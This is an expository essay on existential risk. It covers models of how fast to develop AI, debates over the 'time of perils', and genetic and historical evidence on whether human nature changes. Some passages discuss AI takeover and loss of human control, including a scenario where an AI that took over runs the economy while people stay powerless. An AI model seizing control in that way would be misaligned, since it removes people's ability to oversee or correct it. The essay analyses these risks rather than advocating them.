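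Speed does not reduce transition risk. If the same stage also involves ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90% whether they take 50 years or 100. Hurrying may make each experiment more dangerous. If doubling the pace doubled the risk of each experiment to 2%, humanity would have about a 74% chance of surviving the whole stage at either speed.

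In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That rate could still be slower than the present one, so their conclusion does not support the inference in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. In a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth raises transition risk if danger grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

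The argument for speed also assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how faster progress can increase risk if it doesn't. Let the hazard rate be *A* × *x*, where *A* is the danger from technology and *x* measures how exposed people remain despite safety policies and tools. Suppose *x* falls over time *t* as 1/(1 + *t*)², however fast technology advances. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk levels off at 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting survival. If faster progress makes *A* grow as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. AI might fit this pattern if companies improved its abilities much faster than governments improved their safeguards.

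Slowing AI while speeding up safety research can work much better than slowing everything. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. In the paper's main scenario, which uses judgments by a group called the AI Futures Project, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

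The company could instead spend some months on safety research and then follow its original development path. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so after a year's delay the company could match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could use the rest for more safety research. In one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's services over five years.

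These figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a strict limit and have development finished within 30 months. In Gan's scenario, the necessary safety research takes at least 17 months, even if the company does nothing else. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up the limit or the deadline. The model therefore supports Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could make AI much safer, but only if the research works.

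### The time of perils

The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Anyone who thinks the risk is high today needs something like this hypothesis to expect a long future for humanity.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on it. He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future after this century is

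*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century.

In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. If it starts at 20%, halving it adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of reaching the next century, but humanity can then expect only five centuries' worth of value. If it starts at 2%, halving it adds only 1 point, but humanity can then expect 50 centuries' worth. Rescuing humanity from one danger achieves less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

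This calculation changes if humanity is in a time of perils. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the perilous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth fewer than three, because humanity has only about an 11% chance of reaching safety.

Thorstad concluded in 2022 that the hypothesis was "probably false". In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, he says the arguments for it are inconclusive. People who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology, and he points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so they have to explain why humanity will soon learn to manage it.

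Some expect people to become wiser or more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of these countries does, and might care twenty times as much about existential risk. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but not against the dangers that worry most pessimists. He doubts that a superintelligence able to control the whole Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

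Thorstad takes the economic argument more seriously. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety is a luxury, so that existential risk may rise and then fall as societies grow richer, as some kinds of pollution do. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their model, technology *A* determines how much people could consume, and *x* is the share that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or doing without dangerous products. The hazard rate is proportional to

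*A*^α × *x*^β

where β is larger than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology improves a hundredfold and people choose to consume only 5% of what they could, they consume five times as much as before. But the hazard rate falls by three quarters, since 100 × 0.05² is 0.25.

People's preferences don't change in this model. People gain less from a second car than from their first, so as they grow richer they are willing to pay more to stay alive. This could lead to safety without a change in human nature, such as people becoming kinder or more patient.

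It does require their governments to act on those preferences, and Thorstad doubts that they will. Suppose a safety measure would cost one country $100 billion and give the world $1 trillion in benefits. If that country received 5% of the benefits, it would gain only $50 billion, so it would leave the measure to others, who might reason the same way. Research on safety can also be dangerous, since a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

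Thorstad also objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model made consumption the main source of danger, whereas pessimists worry about technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this criticism, and technology does raise the hazard rate directly in that model. But it still assumes a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, so it doesn't account for countries leaving safety to one another.

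Another reply is that an aligned superintelligence could end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility in *High risk, low reward* but says it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. It is a good reply to his general point about technology, because most inventions give people more power without helping them manage it, while a superintelligence might manage it for them, for example by stopping pandemics or preventing wars. But to reduce the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century, it would have to remove 99.5% of the risk and stay aligned for as long as people relied on it.

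Humanity would also have to survive the system's introduction. Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-off transition risk of 20%, but lowers later risk from 2% a century to 0.1%. Over the next 500 years, humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving if it builds the system and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The two chances become equal after nearly 1,200 years, and over 5,000 years they are about 76% with the system and 36% without it. If a century of safety research could first cut the transition risk to 5%, waiting to build the system would raise the chance of surviving 5,000 years to about 89%.

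### How much risk existing people might accept

The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses this view to estimate how much risk people could accept in exchange for longer lives.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

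(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. If AI raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%. A table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a limit of 67% if those 60 years are also twice as good. The results therefore depend heavily on how much AI could do about ageing, which nobody knows.

Bostrom points out that the limit also differs from person to person. Suppose AI would give everyone an extra 20 years. Someone with five years left could gain by accepting a risk of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25%. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want AI soon than people who are young and comfortable.

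In Bostrom's next model, people can delay launching AI while it becomes safer, but about 2.5% of the population dies during each year of waiting. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year and 3.9 years if it halves each year.

Under his formula, whenever some delay is worthwhile, the risk that remains on the best launch date does not depend on the starting risk. The remaining risk is about 3% if safety research halves the risk each year, 19% if it cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 69% if it cuts the risk by a hundredth each year. Under the model, people should accept more danger when safety research progresses more slowly, because most of them would die before AI became much safer.

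Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after companies have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach advanced AI quickly and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by moving the work to less careful countries, and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

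The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer unconvincing. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to study first, and fears that politicians will take the results literally. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

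Several critics on the forum LessWrong object that the person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses it in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, leaves out much of what existing people want. Many people want their children to have happy lives and want the world to go on after they die. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents to live longer, which is a reason to hurry. He adds that he does not endorse the view as the whole of morality, and that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

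Bostrom is probably right about governments, but even a moderate concern for the future can change his result. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as *F* extra years of their own life, and humanity will survive if nobody builds superintelligence. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*

The limit falls from 97% to 57% if *F* is 1,000 years, and to 12% if *F* is 10,000 years. Nobody has measured *F*, and people may not have a settled value for it. But leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is wrong for anyone who would be sorry to learn that humanity would end soon after their own death.

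Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His first model therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. About 240 million people would survive in the second case, so anyone who cares about humanity's future should consider it less bad.

Another forum critic points out that AI could lead to an outcome worse than death, in which powerful people align AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Some reply that human nature includes altruism, so a few of the powerful would look after the rest. The critic answers that human nature also includes other urges, and asks why the altruists should end up in charge of most people. This dispute is about the fixed-nature claim, and a model that counts only years of life cannot represent it. If this outcome had a 10% chance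 of happening and were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit in Bostrom's first model would fall from 97% to 77%.

The forum critics also ask why Bostrom treats superintelligence as the main hope for longer lives. He agrees that medical progress without it would be a reason to wait longer. In his model, a large fall in death rates before launch makes the best delays longer, though usually not by much, partly because he assumes people care less about the distant future.

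### Wealth, takeover and competition

AI could also make people rich. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants the best overall outcome decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of an additional dollar shrinks as people get richer.

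Two assumptions about well-being lead to very different answers. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit, whereas under bounded utility it approaches a ceiling as consumption rises.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level. Well-being is 6 + ln *c* in the logarithmic case and 7 − 1/*c* in the bounded case. Both start at 6 and at first rise equally fast with consumption.

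In the logarithmic case, each year of growth adds about 0.1 to well-being, while the extinction risk causes an expected loss of 1% of people's current well-being. At first that loss is 0.06, so running the AI is worthwhile. The planner stops after 40 years, when well-being reaches 10 and the loss equals the gain. By then consumption is about 55 times as high, and the planner has accepted a 33% chance of extinction. In the bounded case, the planner stops after about four and a half years, when the risk has reached only about 4%, because people already have most of the well-being that wealth can provide.

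The bounded case is more believable for very large gains, since it is hard to think of anything a thousand times one's present income could buy that would make up for a serious chance of everyone's death. But Bostrom reports that Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The planner is then weighing lives saved against lives risked, so it matters less that people soon have all the goods they want. This makes the medical forecasts more important to the argument than the promise of abundance.

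The planner in Jones's model can stop the AI at any time and keep the wealth it has produced. Real governments might be unable to do either, especially if an AI had taken over. If its goals matched human flourishing perfectly, an AI that took over might run a fully automated economy for people's benefit and make them richer every year. In an economic model that counts only consumption and survival, this would be among the best possible outcomes, even if people could never regain control. Someone who assigns a single probability to "doom" therefore has to say whether doom includes a future in which people are comfortable but powerless.

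Models with a single planner who acts for everyone also leave out competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Ordinary motives can lead to this, because a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival's system kills everyone, but it loses its chance of the profits if the rival's system works.

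Jones's planner would stop once the danger outweighed the benefits, but firms in a race may continue even if they all agree on the risk and would all prefer that everyone stopped. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on firms' resources, and ways for firms to bind themselves in advance can improve outcomes under some conditions. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

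## What genetics and psychology show about change in human nature

People's basic motives could change if their genes change, if they grow up in different circumstances, or if somebody alters those motives on purpose. Evolution has changed human bodies within the past ten thousand years, and living conditions have changed behaviour and test scores within decades. There is much less evidence that basic motives have changed.

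### Selection over ten thousand years

The largest study of recent human evolution comes from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. They tested 9.7 million genetic variants to see whether natural selection had made each one more or less common.

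A variant can become more common in a region because it helps its carriers have surviving children, or because people who carry it move there. To separate these causes, the team measured how closely each pair of people was related, then tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common a variant was after accounting for relatedness. Genetic predictions of height seemed to change greatly over time, but the trend disappeared with this correction.

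Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, and estimate that there are thousands more. The clearest cases involve immunity and skin colour. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost none to about 20% of gene copies in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected against an infection. Selection also changed direction. A variant that makes people with two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis spread until about 3,000 years ago and then declined.

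The pattern extends beyond Europe and its neighbours. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, studied 7,244 people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 strong signals of selection. The anthropologist John Hawks argues in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that farming accelerated evolution by exposing people to new foods and diseases, and by making populations large enough that useful mutations arose more often. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved only where people kept dairy animals. Technology has therefore already changed human biology, although the change took thousands of years.

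### What the scores for behaviour mean

The controversial results concern *polygenic scores*. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it goes with some trait in people alive today. Over ten thousand years, Akbari and colleagues found, the average score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for household income by 1.12 and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. The scores for schizophrenia and smoking fell by about 0.7. (A standard deviation measures how widely people vary. On an IQ test it is 15 points.)

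The study's score captures only part of the genetic influence on test results and none of the influence of food, illness or schooling, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score is not a rise of 11 IQ points. The study therefore does not support the conclusion that the writer Emil Kirkegaard drew when an early version appeared in 2024, that hunter-gatherers were "apparently much duller than the farmers". *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) recounts his conclusion in a critique of such claims.

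The names of the scores can be misleading, as with smoking. Tobacco reached Europe only after 1492, so for nearly all of the period selection cannot have acted against smoking. The variants must have affected something else that mattered at the time. The same applies to schooling in societies without schools. Akbari and colleagues note that the variants linked to schooling today overlap heavily with variants linked to lower body fat, so selection may have acted partly on how people stored energy.

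Carlson, Rice and colleagues (2022) explain in *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples* that researchers can estimate a variant's effect only if living people still differ in it, so a polygenic score omits variants that mattered in the past and have since disappeared. Hawks adds that scores often rely on markers that are only near the variants that affect a trait, and a marker that predicts the trait well in modern Britons may not do so in Bronze Age farmers.

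Akbari and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They found the schooling trend again when they used genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is unrelated to Europe's, but found weaker support in studies that compare members of the same family. Selection therefore probably favoured these variants, but nobody knows which trait it favoured. Most of the rise in the three scores came before about 2,000 years ago, and in twentieth-century Iceland selection reduced the score for schooling.

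The twelve traits that Akbari and colleagues discuss in most detail include walking pace and waist size, but no motives such as kindness, ambition or loyalty. The study is strong evidence that human evolution did not stop in the Pleistocene, but it doesn't show whether people 10,000 years ago wanted status, safety and affection as much as people do now.

### How fast selection could change a motive

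Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the parents' average minus the average of their whole generation, counting each parent once per child. *h*² is the *heritability*, here the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic effects parents pass on.

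Suppose the kinder half of the population averages 2.05 children each and the other half 1.95. Then *S* is about 0.02 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.4, average kindness rises by 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008 standard deviations, per generation. At that rate, it would take 125 generations, or 3,500 years at 28 years per generation, to rise by one standard deviation. The average person would then be as kind as someone at today's 84th percentile.

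| Heritability | Children per person (kinder half, other half) | Change per generation | Time to change by one standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.05 and 1.95 | 0.008 | 3,500 years |
| 0.2 | 2.05 and 1.95 | 0.004 | 7,000 years |
| 0.4 | 2.25 and 1.75 | 0.04 | 700 years |
| 0.4 | 4 and 0 | 0.32 | about 90 years |

The last row is roughly what a dog breeder does. No human society has come close to it.

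A heritability of 0.4 is probably too high for personality. The review *The genetics of neuroticism* cites a comparison in which twin studies gave estimates of 47% and studies of other relatives only 22%. The gap may arise because twins share combinations of genes that parents do not reliably pass on. Such combinations would contribute little to lasting change under selection.

The equation also assumes that selection keeps pushing in one direction for thousands of years, but the direction can reverse much sooner. About 15,000 English wills show that the richest men once left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. According to the review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, this relationship reversed in much of the world with industrialisation.

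Natural selection in Britain today is weak and runs in different directions in different groups. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children, mainly among people on low incomes. Among women who had their first child later, the pattern often reversed. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest that these patterns arise because people who could earn more can afford more children but also give up more pay to look after them.

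Several of the average scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation across 30 years of births. At that pace, a change of one full standard deviation would take about 600 years. Some of the change may reflect who emigrated or who volunteered for the study.

Social change is much faster than selection of this kind. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet in the second half of the twentieth century women in Europe and the United States began having them much later. Anyone who expects AI to transform society within a few decades can ignore natural selection over that period.

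### Fairness in different societies

Societies can differ greatly in behaviour without much genetic change, and economists have measured some of these differences with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares, but if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would take it.

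People rarely play like this. In rich Western societies, the average offer is usually between 30% and 40%, and players refuse offers below 20% about half the time, according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*. *Fair Topologies* recounts that early experiments, mostly in industrial societies, found little variation, which suggested that a sense of fairness was much the same everywhere.

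The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues then ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People tended to offer more where they traded more in markets and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family. The Machiguenga worked mostly within their families, and they hardly ever refused a low offer. In Lamalera, a whaling crew had to agree on how to divide each whale.

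The difference in offers does not by itself show a difference in generosity. If half of players would refuse $20 out of $100, a proposer who offers $20 keeps an average of $40, because half the time he gets $80 and half the time he gets nothing. Offering $45, which almost everyone accepts, leaves him $55. A completely selfish proposer would therefore offer nearly half. The same proposer might offer only $15 and keep $85 among people who accept almost anything.

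That explains the offers but not why people refuse them. Someone who turns down $20 gives up money to punish a stranger, and people in some societies do this much more readily than in others. They may care more about fairness, or they may care equally but have a different idea of what is insulting. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half. Henrich's team linked this to a local custom in which accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt. An Au villager who refuses a large share may be protecting his standing, as may a Londoner who refuses a small one.

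The experiments therefore show that the expression of motives varies widely. The strength of motives may vary too, though the experiments do not prove this. But *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, which draws on several meta-analyses, reports that experiments across societies consistently fail to find the purely money-seeking play that theory predicts.

Henrich's results also give reason for caution about psychology in general. In 2010 he, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan cited an earlier count of studies in leading psychology journals. About 96% of the participants came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population, and many were university students. A pattern found in these participants may be part of human nature, or it may be a habit of people who grow up with schools, wages and supermarkets. Samples this narrow are poor evidence that motives are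 universal. Psychologists also have almost no comparable measurements from before the twentieth century, so these studies are equally poor evidence that motives change.

### The rise and fall of IQ scores

IQ tests offer a longer record. The political scientist James Flynn showed in the 1980s that average scores had risen in fourteen countries, and later work estimated that they rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century. At that rate, scores rise by a standard deviation in 50 years, 70 times as fast as in the worked example of selection. Genes cannot change that fast, so the likely causes are longer schooling, better nutrition and health, smaller families, and more practice at abstract puzzles.

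In several rich countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg examined scores from the tests that young Norwegian men take for military service. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. They found the same rise and fall among brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the decline cannot have happened merely because families with lower scores were having more children.

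An IQ score measures an ability, or at least skill at a certain kind of test, so these trends are not evidence that motives changed. But they do refute a common argument for a fixed human nature, that motives must be hard to change because they are partly inherited. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that twin studies put the heritability of behavioural traits, including intelligence, at about 50% on average. Heritability describes why people in similar conditions differ from one another, and it does not limit how much a whole population can change when conditions do.

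### Choosing embryos

Some parents now try to choose their children's genes. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos. A company can calculate polygenic scores for each one, and the parents decide which to implant. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the leading companies refused to offer selection on traits such as IQ until 2025, and describes how the start-up Nucleus broke with that policy.

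American companies have since begun to offer different kinds of prediction. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus caters to parents who want to choose eye colour or avoid baldness, acne and left-handedness. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote a co-founder of another company, Genomic Prediction, on how interested parents would be in "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT".

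The likely gains are much smaller than that pitch implies. A rough formula gives the average benefit of implanting the highest-scoring embryo instead of one chosen at random:

gain in standard deviations = *i* × *r* × √½

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *i* is how far the best embryo is expected to be above the embryos' average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The last term accounts for siblings differing less from one another than strangers do.

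| Embryos | IQ gain if *r* is 0.3 | IQ gain if *r* is 0.2 | Gain in agreeableness, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points | 0.17 standard deviations |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 3.3 points | 0.22 standard deviations |
| 100 | 8.0 points | 5.3 points | 0.36 standard deviations |

The lower value of *r* may be more realistic. Genetic scores for IQ partly reflect advantages that parents give all their children, such as a house full of books, which don't help in choosing between embryos of the same parents. The geneticist Sasha Gusev warns in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that predicting traits is more complicated in embryos than in adults. Some embryos also fail to implant, which reduces the gain further.

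The last column matters most for the fixed-nature claim. Agreeableness, the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative, is the closest that standard personality tests come to measuring goodwill. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, a large American study, found that common genetic variants accounted for only 4.2% of the differences in agreeableness between people of European ancestry. Even a perfect score built from those variants would correlate with the trait at only about 0.2. Using that score to choose the best of five embryos would move an average child from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Better personality tests might raise the 4.2% figure, because *Personality Genomics* gives a range of 5% to 15% for traits that researchers measure reliably.

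Few parents are likely to select embryos for agreeableness. If 3% of children came from selected embryos, and all their parents chose the most agreeable embryo, average agreeableness would rise by about 0.005 standard deviations a generation, slower than in the worked example of natural selection. The traits that the companies advertise suggest that parents would instead select for health, height or intelligence. Russell's doubt that people would use such power to make anyone kinder still looks reasonable.

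SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes a proposed method of growing eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give parents many more embryos to choose from. But the table shows that twenty times as many embryos would only roughly double the gain.

Critics also object to how companies sell the tests. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* accuses Nucleus of using attractive software to hide widespread uncertainty about the scores. The company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, defends the parents' right to choose. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics warned that the practice had moved too quickly for the evidence.

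No federal law in the United States stops parents from selecting embryos for IQ, but British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. Australian companies do not offer polygenic tests, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*.

### Editing genes and implanting devices

*Germline editing* changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change can pass to later generations. It could in principle do more than embryo selection, because it is not limited to variants the parents already carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in a gene called CCR5, to imitate a natural variant that makes people with two copies resistant to HIV. Akbari and colleagues estimate that natural selection took about 4,000 years to raise that variant's frequency from 2% to 8%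 in West Eurasia. He Jiankui tried to introduce it in one generation, but his edits did not reproduce it exactly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Motives would be far harder to edit than resistance to one virus. A typical variant might shift a behavioural trait by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so a change of one standard deviation would require about a hundred correct edits. Researchers would have to distinguish the variants that cause the effect from those that are only located near them. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit meant to make a child calmer might raise her risk of disease.

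Editing embryos faces higher legal barriers than selecting them. Britain bans implanting edited embryos, a Council of Europe treaty forbids heritable changes in the countries that have ratified it, and the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. In 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. That year Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be safe, so some investors expect the barriers to fall.

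Brain implants can act on people who are already alive. Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in twelve people by September 2025. The device reads brain signals so that people with paralysis can move a cursor or control other equipment. It gives them new abilities but is not designed to change what they want.

Older treatments have changed what people want, sometimes by accident. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, begin to gamble or shop compulsively, and often stop when doctors reduce the dose. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes inside the brain, can relieve severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and has made some Parkinson's patients impulsive. These cases are the clearest evidence that human motives can be physically altered. But the methods are crude, and doctors cannot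 yet strengthen a healthy person's sense of justice.

Unlike germline changes, the effects of drugs and implants are not inherited, so each generation would have to treat the next for human nature to change lastingly. Regulators approve implants only for particular illnesses, after trials, and few healthy people would accept brain surgery to become more considerate.

### How long the claim holds

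Over the next few decades, the claim that human nature is fixed is close to true of the inherited basis of people's motives, because natural selection is too slow to alter it and embryo selection is too weak and too rare. The claim is much weaker when applied to what people regard as fair, whom they trust or what they are willing to fight over, because these depend heavily on how people live.

There is little support for the claim that human nature stays the same over several thousand years. Selection could shift the average strength of a motive by a standard deviation in that time, though it is unknown whether it did so in the past. Genetics therefore does not justify assuming that human weakness will keep existential risk above some minimum for the next 10,000 years. Nor does it justify expecting evolution to make people gentler, since selection has no tendency to favour traits that would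 help civilisation survive.

Deliberate alteration makes it uncertain how soon human nature will change. It can already change individuals, and the main obstacles to changing whole populations are ignorance of how genes and brain circuits produce motives, the law, and a lack of demand. AI could remove the ignorance. If Amodei is right that AI will compress a century of biology into a decade, researchers may learn how to alter motives safely much sooner than the present state of the field suggests. Anyone who expects that revolution in medicine cannot consistently take for granted that human nature will stay as it is. Whether it does would depend on what people, with their present motives, choose to change.

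## What the historical record shows

People in 1800 had roughly the same inherited motives as people today, because natural selection is too slow to have changed them much since. The past two centuries are therefore a rough test of whether outcomes can change while human nature stays the same. Births and health have changed greatly, but researchers still dispute whether war has. Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence about its future than it looks.

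### The quarrel over perfectibility

In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the French mathematician Condorcet hoped that inequality between nations would disappear, that inequality within each nation would shrink, and that people themselves would improve. He wrote this in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution. He expected science and education to strengthen people's minds and morals, and thought nature had set no limit on how far people could improve.

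Condorcet himself also raised the objection that a happier population might outgrow its food supply. He answered that the danger was far off, and that by then people would understand that they owed their children happiness and not just existence. The English philosopher William Godwin went further and guessed that sexual desire might one day die out.

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus found neither answer convincing. In 1798, Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, started from two premises: people need food, and sexual passion "will remain nearly in its present state". If a writer told him that people would eventually turn into ostriches, he said, he would want some sign that their necks were getting longer. He saw no sign that desire was getting weaker. The rest of his argument runs as follows:

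1. When nothing holds it back, population doubles every 25 years, as it had in the United States.
2. Food production can grow by at most a fixed amount every 25 years.
3. Population would therefore soon outgrow food, so something must always hold it down. Misery certainly will, and vice probably will too.
4. No society can therefore give all its members a life of ease.

Malthus put Britain's population at seven million and assumed that the country could just feed them. If the population doubled every 25 years, he calculated, after a century there would be 112 million people and food for only 35 million. For the whole world, he calculated that population would grow 512-fold in 225 years while food grew tenfold.

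Those 225 years ended in 2023. The world's population grew from about a billion when Malthus wrote to eight billion in 2022, doubling three times instead of nine. People on average also eat better than they did in 1798, so food production has grown more than eightfold. Malthus allowed for a tenfold increase only for the sake of argument, and thought no human effort could achieve it.

Malthus was even more wrong about births. Women around the world had about five children each in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. Sexual desire did not die out, as Godwin had imagined it would. Contraception let people act on it without having children, and parents wanted fewer children once most survived, schooling became expensive and more women could earn wages. Malthus was right that the desire would persist, but he wrongly assumed that a fixed motive would keep producing the same behaviour.

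Condorcet's guess about family size was much better. But he also believed that progress would never go backwards unless a cataclysm struck the planet, and the two world wars make that hard to accept.

### Whether war has declined

*The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, is the best-known account of a decline in violence. Pinker estimated that homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and argued that war had become less deadly too. He thinks people have always had both violent and peaceable motives, and that stronger governments, trade and wider education led them to act on the peaceable ones more often, without giving them new motives.

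The evidence on murder is fairly strong. War is much harder to judge, because a few wars cause most of the deaths. *Resources*, a news item from about 2011, reported that yearly battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, but a single large war could reverse that decline.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) compares the sizes of wars to people's heights. If Americans' heights had the same average as now but varied as much as the sizes of wars, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order would find long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

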